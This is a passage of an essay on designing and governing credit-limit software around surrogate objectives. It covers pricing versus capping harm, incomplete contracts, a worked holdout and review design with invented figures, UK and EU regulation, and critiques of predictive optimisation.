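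Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), describes how Wells Fargo strongly rewarded its branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. When the bank tightened the targets, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation.

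The comparison between employees and software holds when actions compete for a limited resource. An employee has only so many hours, and a system with a fixed amount of new credit can give one customer more only by giving another less.

Software responds to a surrogate differently from an employee on a bonus. Employees do some unmeasured work without a bonus because they enjoy it or take pride in it, and the case for a fixed wage depends on this. Software gives no weight to anything outside its objective and constraints. Halving an employee's bonus also makes her pursue the measure less hard, but halving every score in a program's only objective changes nothing, because the same action still scores highest. To weaken a surrogate, the designer has to add a competing term to the objective, such as a penalty for moving far from a customer's current credit limit.

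Designers also have an advantage over employers. They can run the software on thousands of old files before launch to see what it would do, and they can make some actions impossible.

### A price on harm or a limit on it

A bank that cares about both profit and harm can give each unit of harm a fixed monetary value and subtract the total from profit, or it can set a maximum for harm and maximise profit within that limit. Even if the two approaches lead to the same decisions today, they can lead to different ones next year.

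Suppose a bank's lending policy produces h units of harm, and the most profit the bank can earn at that level is 20h − h². With a price of 8 per unit of harm, the bank chooses h = 6. A limit of 6 on harm gives the same result. The table shows what happens when lending becomes less or more profitable.

| Profit at harm level h | Harm chosen with a price of 8 | Harm chosen with a limit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
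| 10h − h² | 1 | 5 |
| 20h − h² | 6 | 6 |
| 30h − h² | 11 | 6 |

When lending becomes more profitable, harm almost doubles under the price. The limit prevents this, but the bank gives up 65 in profit to avoid 5 units of harm, or 13 per unit, although it had decided that avoiding a unit was worth only 8. When lending becomes less profitable, the limit has no effect, and the bank causes 5 units of harm even though it could avoid 4 of them by giving up only 4 in profit for each.

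A price therefore suits harm that the owner is willing to trade for profit, and a limit suits a duty, such as not raising the credit limits of customers in financial difficulty. Both fail if the bank does not notice the harm. A limit on actions is more reliable when harm is hard to detect, because the bank can enforce a rule such as "no more than one credit limit increase a year" without measuring harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find that employers should restrict employees' outside activities most when they cannot easily measure the work they want.

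### Objectives and incomplete contracts

Even a designer who combines prices and limits carefully will leave something out. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared this problem with contract law in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A contract cannot cover every situation, because the parties cannot foresee them all and because some terms would cost too much to write or be impossible for a court to verify. An objective for software is incomplete for much the same reasons.

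Incomplete contracts still work reasonably well because people fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its way, the robot may knock it over, because doing so does not reduce its reward. A human worker would walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows what her employer would want and that a court or a colleague would take the same view. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers need to find ways for AI systems to draw on such shared norms too.

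A model that sets card limits has no access to these norms. A more modest remedy, from the economics of contracts, is to settle in advance who decides in cases the contract doesn't cover. For a bank, this means naming the people who can overrule or stop the system and specifying when they must step in.

### A worked design for card limits

Suppose a bank reviews its card customers each January, and its system selects 100,000 of them for a higher limit. The system predicts that the increases will be worth an average of £40 each over two years, after a charge for harm. All the figures in this example are invented. One possible design has six parts.

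| Part | In this example | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written goal | Lifetime profit, minus £400 for each customer whom a higher limit puts into persistent debt | Managers have to agree on the £400 | Customers suffer in other ways, such as by cutting back on food |
| Surrogate | Predicted two-year profit, minus £400 times the predicted risk of persistent debt | The bank has to build and check two models | Losses arrive after the second year |
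| Limits | No increase for anyone in financial difficulty, and at most £1,000 a year for anyone else | The bank loses income from customers who could have managed more | The bank does not notice a customer's difficulty |
| Randomised holdout | 5,000 of the selected customers keep their old limits for two years | About £200,000, if the prediction is right | The system wrongly passes over other customers |
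| Review date | The bank compares predictions with results after two years | Analysts' time | Errors do damage before the review |
| Replacement rule | Staff take over if the measured gain is below £20 | The bank sometimes withdraws a good system | A mediocre surrogate passes |

The people who run the system need the written goal to tell whether the surrogate has failed. The £400 is the weight on harm, λ, which managers have to choose because no dataset contains it.

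The surrogate covers only two outcomes, partly because errors are easier to notice in a simple one. Before launch, the bank could ask its staff how they would raise the surrogate without serving the goal, an exercise that Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, calls pre-gaming. A branch manager might point out that payment holidays would postpone losses into the third year. Manheim also advises designers to ask whether a measure causes the goal or only accompanies it, what the data will cost, and how easily someone could tamper with them.

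The £1,000 cap keeps the system close to limits that the bank has already tried, where the system's predictions are more likely to be accurate. It also reduces the damage that any single error can do.

The bank can use the holdout to test whether the increases cause the predicted gain. Suppose the two-year result, after the charge for harm, has a standard deviation of £500 per customer. With 5,000 customers in the holdout and 95,000 outside it, the bank can measure the average gain to within about £14 at 95% confidence, which is enough to distinguish a gain of £40 from no gain, but not from a gain of £30. A holdout of 2,500 would halve the cost and widen the margin to about £20. To learn about customers the system does not select, the bank would also have to raise some of their limits at random, which has the same kind of cost as approving loans at random.

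The replacement rule sets the threshold at £20, half the predicted gain. The bank then has a 0.3% chance of withdrawing the system by mistake if the true gain is £40, and the same chance of keeping it by mistake if the true gain is zero. With the smaller holdout, both chances rise to 2.4%. If the true gain is £20, the bank is equally likely to keep or withdraw the system, whatever the size of the holdout.

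The bank should set this rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, managers who like the system can explain away a poor result, for example by blaming the economy. The holdout makes that excuse harder to defend, since customers on the old limits face the same economy.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) describe a related problem in *Unpacking the Black Box* with rules that depend only on outcomes such as the overall default rate. A lender that expects to be punished for high defaults even in a recession may protect itself by refusing every risky borrower. Comparing customers with a holdout group avoids much of this problem.

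The design's main weakness is the two-year wait. If each increase actually loses £8, the bank will lose about £1.6 million on two rounds before the review. The bank can check missed payments after six and twelve months and stop early if they are much worse than in the holdout. But each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, so the early thresholds should be stricter than the final one. Monitoring without labels can reveal a change in the mix of customers, but not whether the increases work.

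Some cases should go to staff from the start, such as those where a customer's file is unlike any in the training data. If this applies to 2% of the selected customers and each case takes 15 minutes, staff will need 500 hours a year. These staff may still approve whatever the software suggests. If the system fails its review, staff take over all the cases, which serves the same purpose as a fallback objective but costs far more.

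### What regulators require

Some UK banks already have to do some of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, published its *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023 for those with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to give each model a clear statement of purpose, have people independent of its developers validate it, monitor its performance, and have a process for restricting it if it performs poorly.

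The review date and replacement rule would help the bank to meet these expectations. But the PRA does not ask for a randomised holdout, and a bank could follow the principles with a well-tested default model that does not measure harm. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, fills part of this gap by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes those customers receive.

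The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. A model that sets card limits by predicting default would probably count as high-risk if a bank used it for customers in the EU. The Act's duties for such systems, which do not apply yet, include managing risks, keeping records and designing the system so that people can oversee it.

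The Act also requires technical documentation that states what the system is designed to optimise for. A provider would therefore have to write down its surrogate, but would not have to show experimentally that maximising the surrogate serves the true objective.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics doubt that better design is enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They consider such systems illegitimate by default and would require developers to show why a particular one is not harmful.

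A review of 387 articles, reports and web pages found 47 examples of systems designed around a surrogate and examined eight closely. One was Upstart, an American lending platform that uses repayment or future salary as a surrogate for creditworthiness. Upstart claims to fully automate more than three-quarters of its loan decisions.

Four of the seven flaws that Wang and colleagues list also appear in the card limit and loan examples above: good predictions can lead to bad decisions, the target differs from the goal, the training data differ from the cases the system is applied to, and people respond strategically.

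The other three concern how the system treats individuals. Accuracy can differ between groups in ways that adjusting the algorithm cannot fully fix. People often have no effective way to contest a decision. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many because of incorrect data. Individual lives are also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137.

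Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and cheap. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing their flaws makes them much less attractive, because experiments take years and a proper appeals process needs staff. The card-limit design supports this argument, since it needs a two-year experiment costing about £200,000 and people to handle difficult cases.

The evidence is weaker on whether such systems are worse than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their importance and adequate documentation, so the sample may not be typical, and some of the evidence against the systems is partial. They also accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased.

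People who make decisions without software also rely on surrogates. A loan officer who trusts her impression of an applicant is predicting repayment and, like an automated system, never learns what happened to the people she turned down. Managers at Wells Fargo pursued a bad target without an algorithm.

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) formalises part of this reply. Suppose an employer wants to hire productive people but has only performance reviews, which are biased against one group. The reviews still contain some information about productivity, so an employer that wants to be fair should train its model on them and then correct for the bias, for example by setting a different threshold for that group. In the paper's economic model, firms that use algorithms also discriminate less than people do, provided the firms disclose their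 data, training method and decision rule to the regulator.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The employer has to know roughly how biased the reviews are, and the result about discrimination assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, whichever group they belong to. The law may also forbid separate thresholds.

Full disclosure may also be unrealistic. Blattner and colleagues assume that a regulator sees only a simplified description of a lender's model. They used credit reports of people with newly opened credit cards to build models designed to widen the gap in predicted risk between minority applicants and others. Auditing a model's average behaviour reduced this gap by more than 40%, and auditing the variables most closely linked to group membership reduced it by more than half. Requiring a model simple enough to understand fully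 would have made predictions less accurate.

The reply is convincing where the alternative is a loan officer whose decisions nobody checks. It does not justify a system that gives people no way to correct a mistake, since a customer can at least argue with a loan officer. Machine learning and unaided judgement are also not the only options. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that simple formulas a person can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

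The bank could test the alternatives by randomly assigning customers to the software, a simple formula or its credit committee, and applying the same £400 charge for persistent debt to each group. After two years it would know which method had best served its stated goal, although the customers might still disagree with the £400 figure.
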